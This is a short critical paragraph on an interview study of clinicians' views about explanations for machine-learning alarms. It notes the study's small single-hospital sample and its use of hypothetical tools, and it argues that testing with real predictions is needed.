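The ten interviewees came from one hospital, most already knew something about machine learning, and they were responding to hypothetical tools. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians' Voice*, conducted further interviews because most research on explanations still lacked input from the people meant to use them. Interviews can identify what to build, but only a test with real predictions, including wrong ones, would show whether clinicians who ask for the variables behind an alarm misread them during a night shift.
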